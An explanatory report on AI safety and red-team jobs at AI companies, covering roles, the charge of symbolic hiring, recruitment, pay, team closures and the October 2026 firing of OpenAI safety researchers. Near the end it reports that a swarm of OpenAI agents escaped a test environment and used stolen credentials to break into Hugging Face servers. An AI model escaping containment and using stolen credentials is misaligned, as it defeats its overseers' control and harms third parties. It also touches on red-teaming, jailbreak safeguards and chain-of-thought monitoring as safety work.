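# AI safety and red-team jobs inside companies: hiring, job security, influence and the charge of symbolic hiring

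## What are AI safety and red-team jobs, and what is a symbolic hire?

AI companies employ people to look for, measure and reduce the harm their products could do. These safety staff work at developers of large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They also work at older technology firms that have built AI into search or social media. They include research scientists, engineers, biologists, project managers and editors.

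Public trust in technology companies fell sharply in the 2010s, and by 2018 the press was calling the backlash a "techlash". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) recounts how companies then published ethical principles and hired experts to work on fairness, transparency and accountability, and how critics soon accused them of ethics washing. Ethics washing means using ethics or safety activity to improve a reputation without changing conduct. Applied to employees, the accusation is that a company hires some of them for show.

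### The kinds of job

Companies' own job advertisements give a concrete picture of the work, with the drawback that recruiters write them to attract applicants.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* joins a team that works on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The team produces training methods, environments and data that teach agents better judgment where mistakes have serious consequences. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* works on the base model, which later training refines, and looks for the point where unsafe behaviour emerges. That team's stated aim is "safer, more capable base models", so the same people may do both safety work and capabilities work, which expands what systems can do.

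Dangerous-capability evaluators find out what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* builds automated tests of hacking, biological and chemical research, and autonomous replication, which is a system's ability to copy itself and keep running. "RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The tests show whether a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds, and the evaluators write up the results in capability reports. In a similar OpenAI post, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, the evaluator must also keep old tests up to date.

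Safeguards engineers build the protections. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* designs systems to prevent, monitor and detect criminal use of a model and to act against the users responsible. The engineer has to weigh how much misuse a safeguard catches against added delay, lost usefulness and users' privacy. Program managers such as Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* then make sure the protections are in place for a launch.

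Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave so that somebody can fix the fault. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to military exercises, which the US government formalised during the Cold War, and later to computer security. Companies use permanent employees, contracted experts, volunteers and online piece-workers, on widely differing terms. One expert role, OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and includes running a bounty programme that rewards outside researchers for finding faults. Job titles are a poor guide to the work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team belongs to the company's policy organisation and, according to the advertisement for its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, spends 2026 on research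 into highly autonomous systems.

Responsible AI practitioners work on fairness, transparency, privacy and similar matters, often in companies that sell products other than AI models. They produce guidelines, software toolkits, documentation and audits. Academics have studied this group most closely. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that the work had become more professional and routine, but that many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

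Finally, some safety jobs involve writing the system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* specialist collects drafts from dozens of researchers, edits them into plain prose and looks for claims that contradict each other.

### From a finding to a decision

Suppose a new model, asked the right series of questions, can help a novice complete a hard step in growing a dangerous microbe. This example is hypothetical, but the duties in it come from the companies' job postings.

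Someone has to test for a danger before it can be found. A biosafety specialist shapes the questions and decides what counts as success, and an evaluator runs the tests at scale. The tests miss a danger if nobody has listed it, or if the evaluator leaves out the tools a real attacker would add. This is why Anthropic wants evaluators who can get the most out of a model, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

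If the test exposes the problem, the red-teamer writes a report. A reviewer at OpenAI judges its quality and turns it into a "risk call" with recommended next steps. Reviewers rank ambiguous findings by severity, feasibility, novelty and likely impact. They can dismiss a true finding because the report lacks detail or because they think a textbook would help the novice just as much.

The next step is to compare the result with the safety framework. A result below the threshold triggers no action, however much it worries the person who found it, so whoever sets the threshold influences every later case. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this duty falls to the holder of that post, who manages the company's framework.

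The next stage is the launch gate, the point before release when a safety finding can delay or stop a product. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* must make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". An Anthropic job advertisement uses almost the same words for its evaluators' reports, but the part promoting the job says the engineer's code "determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released". Informing a decision gives an employee much less power than determining it, because executives can still release the model unchanged however well the employee does the work.

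Executives who accept the finding may hold the model back or release it with a safeguard. If they release it, engineers have to fix the problem while under pressure to keep the product fast and useful. A filter that stops only the crudest version of the request would let managers treat the problem as solved while the danger remains.

The system card is the last stage at which the finding can be left out. Its editor checks drafts against internal communications and challenges weak explanations, but has to meet a launch date and persuade colleagues "without direct authority", as Anthropic puts it. Executives may already have decided whether to release the model by then, and leaving the finding out keeps outsiders from judging that decision.

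It is hard to establish how often findings lead to no action. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made at least one recommendation that nobody carried out, but that figure doesn't show what share of findings this happens to.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists had a theory of such gaps long before AI companies had safety teams. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations contain so many offices and programmes with little bearing on their daily work. They argued that people come to regard certain departments and professions as things any proper organisation has. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not these additions achieve anything. In one of their examples, organisations adopt safety professions once law, unions and public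 opinion support them.

The new structure costs money and gets in the way. An organisation could refuse it, shut itself off from outsiders, admit that the structure does not fit the work, or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan see drawbacks in all of these. They expect decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure but loosens its connection to what people do. Managers delegate the subject to professionals and stop monitoring the work. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and data on results disappear from view. Hospitals, they wrote, "try to ignore information on cure rates".

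This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that ceremony produces "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often make things work behind the façade. Ceremony can also be expensive. In one of their examples, a university hires a Nobel Prize winner and gains prestige and perhaps grants, but gets less teaching for its money. High pay is therefore weak evidence that an employer means to use somebody's work. OpenAI has offered $380,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity for its cybersecurity safeguards post, which shows that the company wants to hire such a person but not for what purpose.

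The 1977 paper is a theoretical argument. Many of its examples come from schools and hospitals, where results are hard to measure. Meyer and Rowan thought that firms have less room for ceremony when customers can easily judge the product. AI developers fall in between, because their customers soon notice whether a model writes good code but can hardly tell whether the company tested it thoroughly for danger.

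Ali and colleagues applied the theory to technology companies, using later sociologists' distinction between two problems. In the first, a company doesn't follow its own policy, as when it promises a test before every launch and skips it. In the second, the company follows the policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose, as when it runs the test faithfully but the test does nothing to reduce harm. They think AI ethics is especially prone to the second problem, since outcomes are hard to measure and an openly broken promise looks like a moral failure. In their 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, people described friendly colleagues but a lack of authority and resources. Ali and colleagues suggest that this "perhaps" reflects a role that was symbolic by design. The interviews can't establish whether it was, because they record what workers experienced, not what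 executives intended.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, added the effect on outsiders, using American employment law as her subject. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in broad terms and left employers to work out what compliance meant. Edelman (2016) argues in *Working Law* that managers responded with policies and training programmes that were often largely symbolic, and that courts then treated having these programmes as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation can point to a structure that represents obedience to the law, whether or not the people the law protects are treated fairly.

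A good deal of evidence supports the part about courts. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges' deference to such structures grew over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout and when judges had to rule on features of the organisation that they could not observe. Regulators, customers and journalists are in much the same position when they look at an AI company's safety work, but Edelman's data do not show whether a visible safety team satisfies them as easily.

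### What makes a hire symbolic

A symbolic hire is a person whom a company employs mainly for the impression the post makes, without intending to act on their work. Both conditions are necessary, because almost any safety post does some good to a company's image, and a company may welcome that while taking the work seriously. The definition therefore depends on the company's intention. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, by the sociologist Dobbin, similarly describes executives who adopt structures to symbolise equality "with no intention" of changing how they hire or promote. Decoupling, a gap between structure and practice, is a wider idea because it can happen without anybody planning it.

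Whether a hire is symbolic depends on the intentions of the people who could act on the work. A team leader may recruit someone sincerely while the executives above have decided to ignore whatever the team finds. Intentions also change, and a real post can become symbolic under a new chief executive. An employer may also act on any finding that is cheap to fix but on none that would delay a launch. It seems better to describe such a post as real for small matters and symbolic for launch decisions than to choose one label.

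The employee's own attitude does not enter into it. Symbolic hires may be excellent at their work and believe in it.

Three other kinds of job look much like symbolic hires from outside, but are not. In a weak job, the employer wants the work to count but has given the employee too little authority, time or money. In a job where the research fails, the employer would have used the results, but the method did not work. A standby job exists for rare events. For example, a specialist in biological weapons may go through several launches without finding anything that should stop one. Any of these jobs may leave the public as badly protected as a symbolic hire would.

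Since outsiders cannot observe intention, they have to infer it from what a company does. Five signs help:

1. Authority over release. Can the holder delay or stop a launch, or only advise? If executives can overrule the advice, do they have to give reasons in writing?
2. Resources against promises. The fair comparison is between what the company has publicly undertaken to do and the staff, computing power and time it has provided. Salaries say little, for the reason already given.
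3. Access to information. Safety staff need to see the model, the launch schedule and earlier findings while there is still time to change something.
4. Response to unwelcome findings. What did the company do when a finding would have cost it money or time?
5. Fate after dissent. Do people who object keep their jobs, their projects and their access, and does anyone fill the post if they leave?

Some signs of a symbolic hire are stronger evidence than others. A post without authority or money may be weak rather than symbolic. The employer's response to unwelcome findings is more telling, especially when the remedy would have taken little money or effort, because an employer who means to use the work has no reason to ignore such a warning. When research fails, an employer who wanted the answer will usually ask why and try another method. A specialist on standby may go years without stopping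 a launch, so the thing to check is whether they see each new model in time to raise an alarm. What happens to specialists after they dissent needs the most careful interpretation, since companies also dismiss people for ordinary reasons and the two sides often give different accounts.

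## How do companies recruit safety staff, and how many do they employ?

Companies recruit safety staff as they do most technical staff, from universities, their own engineering teams and rival companies. Safety research also has its own recruitment route, the short fellowship, in which a newcomer works on a research project for a few months under an experienced mentor. The fellowship also serves as a long job trial for the company.

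### Company fellowships and residencies

Anthropic began its Fellows Program in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career engineers and scientists who wanted to move into safety research. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It reports that over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined the company to work on safety full-time. If that share held for all 200, about 70 people would have joined this way. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the others wanted a job there but didn't get one, so an applicant can't use the figure to estimate their chance of being hired.

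Fellows are not Anthropic employees. They choose among projects that the company's researchers propose, and more than 65% have published work from the fellowship. They mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for graduate students. They may therefore see little of the company's unreleased systems. Constellation, an outside recruiting partner, handled applications and interviews for the round that closed in January 2026. Anthropic did not sponsor visas for that round, so applicants needed the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

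OpenAI has two programmes of this general kind, only one of which is about safety. The other, the Residency, started in April 2022 and hires researchers and engineers from other fields as full employees for six months. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that it took about 30 people a year, that nearly every resident who did well got a permanent offer, and that everyone who got an offer had accepted it. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* says only that "some Residents may be considered" for permanent roles, depending on performance and business needs. Residents join research teams across the company, so these figures don't show how many went into safety.

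In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship for outsiders, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, a mentor and credit for using OpenAI's models, in return for producing a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get no access to internal systems, and OpenAI did not mention a job at the end when it announced the fellowship. This may suit researchers who want to stay independent, but the general programme offers a clearer path to a permanent job at OpenAI.

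### Outside training, universities and rivals

The best-known outside programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit fellowship based in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) describes how it chose its summer 2026 cohort from about 2,200 applicants. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short. On the experimental research track, a second automated stage scored candidates on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 advanced. Mentors then ranked the applicants to their own projects. MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants.

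Some of those mentors work for the companies that later hire fellows. Anthropic's Alignment Science team hosted fellows in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme, and the call for the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mentors can watch how a fellow handles a failed experiment, which they couldn't see in an interview. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

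It is less clear how many MATS alumni work inside AI companies. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruiting notice, reports that 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security. Its count of more than 200 at named employers combines Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with a British government institute and several nonprofits. Only 18 people from the latest cohort answered the 2025 survey. The survey lists all 18 as working at a "frontier lab", the usual term for a developer of the most advanced models, and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

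Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they need no PhD, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. OpenAI sets no formal education requirement for residents, though it expects the same mathematics and programming from them as from permanent staff. Universities still pass notices of these programmes on to their graduate students, so many people who appear to have been hired straight from a doctorate may have come through a fellowship first. Specialist posts such as biosafety red-teaming have stricter experience requirements.

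Figures on transfers into safety jobs within companies are scarce, and the best-documented case is a move away from safety work. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that the company's previous head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, moved in 2024 to a job on AI reasoning in which safety was only a related part. Moves between rival companies are easier to trace when the person is prominent. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), he left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, which now quotes his praise on its fellowship page.

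### What the jobs pay

OpenAI advertised its Head of Preparedness post in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity. The table compares that salary with other published rates, with pay for short programmes converted to a full year.

| Post | Work | Advertised pay | Rate per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Safety, senior | $555,000 plus equity | $555,000 | Rogelberg |
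| Cybersecurity safeguards researcher, OpenAI | Safety | $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity | the same | OpenAI's job advertisement |
| Resident, OpenAI | General research, entry level | $18,300 a month plus equity | $219,600 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Fellow | Safety research, not an employee | $3,850 a week plus benefits | about $200,000 | University of Chicago |
| MATS fellow, autumn 2026 | Safety research, outside training | $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel | $60,000 | *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* |

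The senior safety salaries are not token sums, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI pays safety staff less than equally senior capabilities staff. The nearest general research post in the table is the Residency, which is a trainee post and so a poor comparison for the head of a programme. A fairer comparison is between the Residency and OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which lasts nearly as long but has a different purpose. Residents get a salary, equity, health insurance and employee status, while safety fellows get a stipend whose size OpenAI did not give in the announcement.

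Advertised salaries also leave out equity and bonuses, the part of pay that varies most. In the summer of 2025 Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of over $100 million, and its packages for elite researchers could pass $300 million over four years, according to Lazarus. That comes to $75 million a year, about 135 times the preparedness salary. The ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares total pay for a handful of people at one company with base pay at another. Still, it shows that a salary range reveals little about pay at the top of this market, where companies settle equity and bonuses in private.

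### Counting safety staff

There seems to be no reliable count of safety staff that covers all the large developers and uses one definition. The broadest estimate is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which puts the whole field at about 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. It lists the known organisations and estimates the full-time equivalents at each, so two half-time researchers count as one. The technical list has 70 organisations, including both companies and nonprofits.

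*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the field. Discussion of the analysis identified a flaw in how it estimates growth. It assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. This overstates staff numbers in the early years, so the estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff is probably too low. It also makes one commenter's impression that safety research has grown more slowly than capabilities research less certain.

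Even so, competition for entry-level posts is probably strong. Growth of 21% a year on a base of 600 technical posts would add roughly 125 a year. MATS took about that many people in the summer of 2026 alone, and it now runs three cohorts a year. If posts have grown only at that pace, companies can be very selective about juniors.

Anthropic's own statement about its fellows gives a starting point for estimating the share of its staff who work on safety. Some 70 former fellows in full-time safety work would be 1.4% of a workforce that Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an unsigned news digest, puts at roughly 5,000. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this figure leaves out everybody who arrived by another route. The 1.4% is also more than twice the figure for all of Google DeepMind, but the gap probably reflects the methods more than the companies. The Anthropic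 figure relies on the company's description of what its recruits went on to do, while the DeepMind figure is an outsider's estimate of a research group a year earlier.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 2026. The institute campaigns for stronger control of AI, and its finding rests partly on the fact that xAI did not answer a survey that included questions about safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did answer. The index could have missed a small, unannounced team, but a company with a substantial one would have had good reason to mention it.

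No comparable total seems to be public for OpenAI or Meta. Counting teams by name can also mislead. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A count of those teams would show three losses even if every member had continued the same work elsewhere in the company. It would also miss the staff of Safety Systems, the division that includes the preparedness post, according to SiliconANGLE.

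Each way of counting safety staff has its own bias. In its statements, a company can use whichever definition makes it look best. Counts of professional profiles rely on job titles, so they include a content moderator with "safety" in the title but miss an engineer who builds misuse filters under a generic title. Author lists on safety papers include fellows who are not employees and omit evaluators whose reports stay internal.

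A company's share of safety staff can vary widely depending on who is counted and which staff total is used. In a hypothetical company of 5,000, 60 alignment researchers make up 1.2% of staff. Including 90 evaluators and safeguards engineers raises the share to 3%, and including another 150 people who handle reports of abuse raises it to 6%. Dividing the 60 alignment researchers by a research staff of 1,000 also gives 6%. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an employee of one academic centre pointed out that the analysis counted 25 people there, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on the risks of advanced AI.

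A staffing ratio means little without a definition of safety staff, and comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Tracking one company over time using the same definition would be more informative, but companies have mostly not published the figures this requires.

### Safety as a recruiting asset

Companies compete for very few top researchers. Lazarus cites estimates that only about 2,000 people worldwide can push forward the most advanced language models. These researchers can get a high salary almost anywhere, so other considerations matter more when they choose an employer, including whether they think it is making the world more dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to a similar motive when he said "missionaries will beat mercenaries" in the contest with Meta. The mission he meant is building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what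 people can. Many researchers find that mission attractive only if they believe the company will pursue it safely.

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI investor says that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. One investor's view is weak evidence, but some of Curi's reporting on OpenAI is consistent with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI, however, said its policy follows from how fast the technology is advancing.

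A poor reputation on safety can lead staff to leave and start a competitor. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, partly out of concern that the company was putting commercial success ahead of safety. The group included people who could build models as well as people worried about the risks, and it founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

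A reputation for safety also helps companies fill capabilities posts. Anthropic's fellowship began as a programme for safety research alone. By September 2026, USC Viterbi's notice to engineering students, *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), listed five tracks, including reinforcement learning (training models by reward) and the performance of machine-learning systems. Work in both areas usually makes models more capable or cheaper to run, although safety researchers use it too. Applicants on every track are asked to have an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI.

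Some people trained for safety work end up in capabilities teams. In a 2024 survey for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni who had finished the full programme said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The number is very small, and the survey predates most of the programme's growth.

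All this gives a company a motive to keep a visible safety team whether or not it acts on the team's findings. If that were the main motive, the people on the team would be symbolic hires. But the need to recruit also makes hiring for show riskier, because researchers change employers often and talk to former colleagues. A candidate who asks around can learn whether anyone acts on the team's reports. Beginners are easier to impress with a well-known name and a fellowship because they know fewer people inside the company.

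Timing can make a recruiting effort look like public relations. OpenAI publicised its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its main activities in tax filings. The Next Web noted the timing and observed that the fellowship sends safety questions to outsiders instead of rebuilding internal teams. The second point is stronger, because the article can hardly have prompted the fellowship. A programme with mentors, office space and a partner organisation takes more than a few hours to arrange, though the article may have influenced when OpenAI announced it.

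### What the adverts promise

Besides setting thresholds, the person hired for the advertised preparedness role would determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release, according to SiliconANGLE. Quartz quoted the advert's phrase "operationally scalable safety pipeline" and described the role as less about moral philosophy than "industrial plumbing". Altman said the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

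Safety staff do not necessarily have the final say over releases. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of executives.

Anthropic makes a more modest promise to its fellows and backs it with an example. One early fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic says the work became a key component of the safeguards it uses for models that reach the third level of its safety policy. The company picked the example itself, and one success among more than 200 fellows doesn't show how often this happens. But the example links a specific finding to a safeguard, so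 applicants can ask about it in interviews.

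## How secure are safety jobs?

An applicant who trusts the advert still has to consider how long the job will last. A company can end a safety job by dismissing the person, closing the team or moving the person to other work. Team closures are the best documented of these, because journalists report them and companies then have to comment. The later careers of ordinary team members are mostly unknown.

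### Teams that companies closed, cut or moved

The table sets out the main reported cases since 2020. A dash means unknown.

| Date | Team or staff | Size | What happened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 and February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Two co-leads | Timnit Gebru left in a dispute over a research paper and said Google had fired her; Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell about two months later | Google said Gebru had resigned and Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company |
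| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | – | Elon Musk, the new owner, laid off almost the whole team | Stopping financial losses |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | 7, down from about 30 in 2020 | Microsoft laid off the remaining members | Company-wide job cuts; other offices would continue the work |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | – | Meta split the team up and sent most members to generative AI products | Bringing staff closer to product development |
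| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | – | OpenAI closed the team after both leaders left | Spreading the work across research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | – | OpenAI closed the team when its head resigned | – |
| October 2025 | Meta, product risk review | More than 100 | Meta laid them off | Automation of routine reviews |
| Winter 2025–26 | xAI, safety staff | Three senior people | They left within a few weeks of each other | – |
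| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Six or seven | OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its members | Routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | – | OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team | "Streamlining"; OpenAI denies the closure |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | 90 | Google moved the team to its global affairs division | – |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, three safety staff | Three | OpenAI dismissed them | Breaches of rules on sensitive information |

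Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter that could explain much of this list. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritises their work for a while. Then executives lose interest, commercial pressure grows and the team's funding shrinks. Some members speak out, and the company disbands the team in a reorganisation, announcing that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

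Microsoft comes closest to the funding part of that cycle. Its Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in 2023 that a reorganisation had cut the team to seven people in October 2022, and that a manager had told staff executives strongly wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft disbanded the team five months after the reorganisation. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, so it still had a policy but had lost some of the people who turned it into product decisions, which is one way decoupling can begin.

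Other cases follow a different course. Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team but kept the team. Twitter closed its team within days of a change of owner, too soon for enthusiasm to have faded gradually. At OpenAI, leaders resigned first and the closures followed. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) describes the superalignment team as a year old when it closed, after the departures of Jan Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever, a founder of the company. When Miles Brundage resigned, OpenAI also closed the team he led, AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. A team built around one or two senior people may not outlast them, so junior members' job security depends partly on how long their leaders stay.

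The preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could contribute to catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, had the most complicated history. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over after Aleksander Mądry's reassignment in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Candela gave up the post in early 2025 and became an "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. But in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness again.

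The revival may have been brief. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company put safety and research under one vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the explanation in its title. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since the same people can keep running the same tests after losing their shared manager and budget.

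Google's reorganisation involved no reported job losses. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the worry that a team outside DeepMind, the company's AI research arm, would lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. Access is the easiest of these to check, because it depends on whether the team sees new models before release. A team can still do technical work outside the research division, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does within the company's policy organisation.

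CNN reported in January 2026 that three xAI safety staff, including the head of product safety, had recently announced their departures. They gave no reasons. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute did not find a meaningful safety team at xAI. That may be because nobody had replaced the three, but xAI did not respond to the institute, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

The table is biased towards safety teams that closed, because closures make the news, while new teams usually don't and nobody reports on teams that simply carry on. Adding more cases wouldn't remove this bias. The table also leaves out capabilities teams. Fast-growing technology companies reorganise constantly, so without knowing how long an ordinary research team lasts at OpenAI or Meta, we can't tell how much sooner safety teams close.

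### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals followed a serious testing failure in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI let two outside organisations examine the incident: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does AI safety research.

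Two of the three worked on that investigation. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. He mainly studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and had tried to find out why it had dropped in the company's Astra models. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang was a program manager who co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

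The three say they were given different reasons for being fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni recalled OpenAI telling him on a call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an insinuation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied having shared any. Wang said she was told she had been fired for accessing an executive's email.

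On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied giving *The Information*, a technology news site, the material for an article about model designs that are harder to monitor. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the rules, which OpenAI was still writing because an investigation like this had never happened before. They also wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and had understood that senior people supported the work.

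Wang says a technical fault left her with access to the executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. By her account, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

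In the letter, Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring them, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups under rules that make clear what is permitted. They feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was already making former colleagues afraid to speak.

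OpenAI broadened its account over the following days. On 1 October it told *The Wall Street Journal* that the three had broken policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", which could cover both an executive's inbox and conversations with METR. On 9 October it said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group.

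That last statement is hard to reconcile with another that OpenAI gave to *Fortune*. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. Yet denying that the misconduct was limited to the evaluator work suggests that some of it happened there. Korbak maintains that METR was the only reason he heard.

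OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least part of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete themselves. This doesn't settle whether they leaked secrets, because security-minded people who don't leak also use disappearing messages. Once the messages are gone, the researchers can't use them to clear themselves either.

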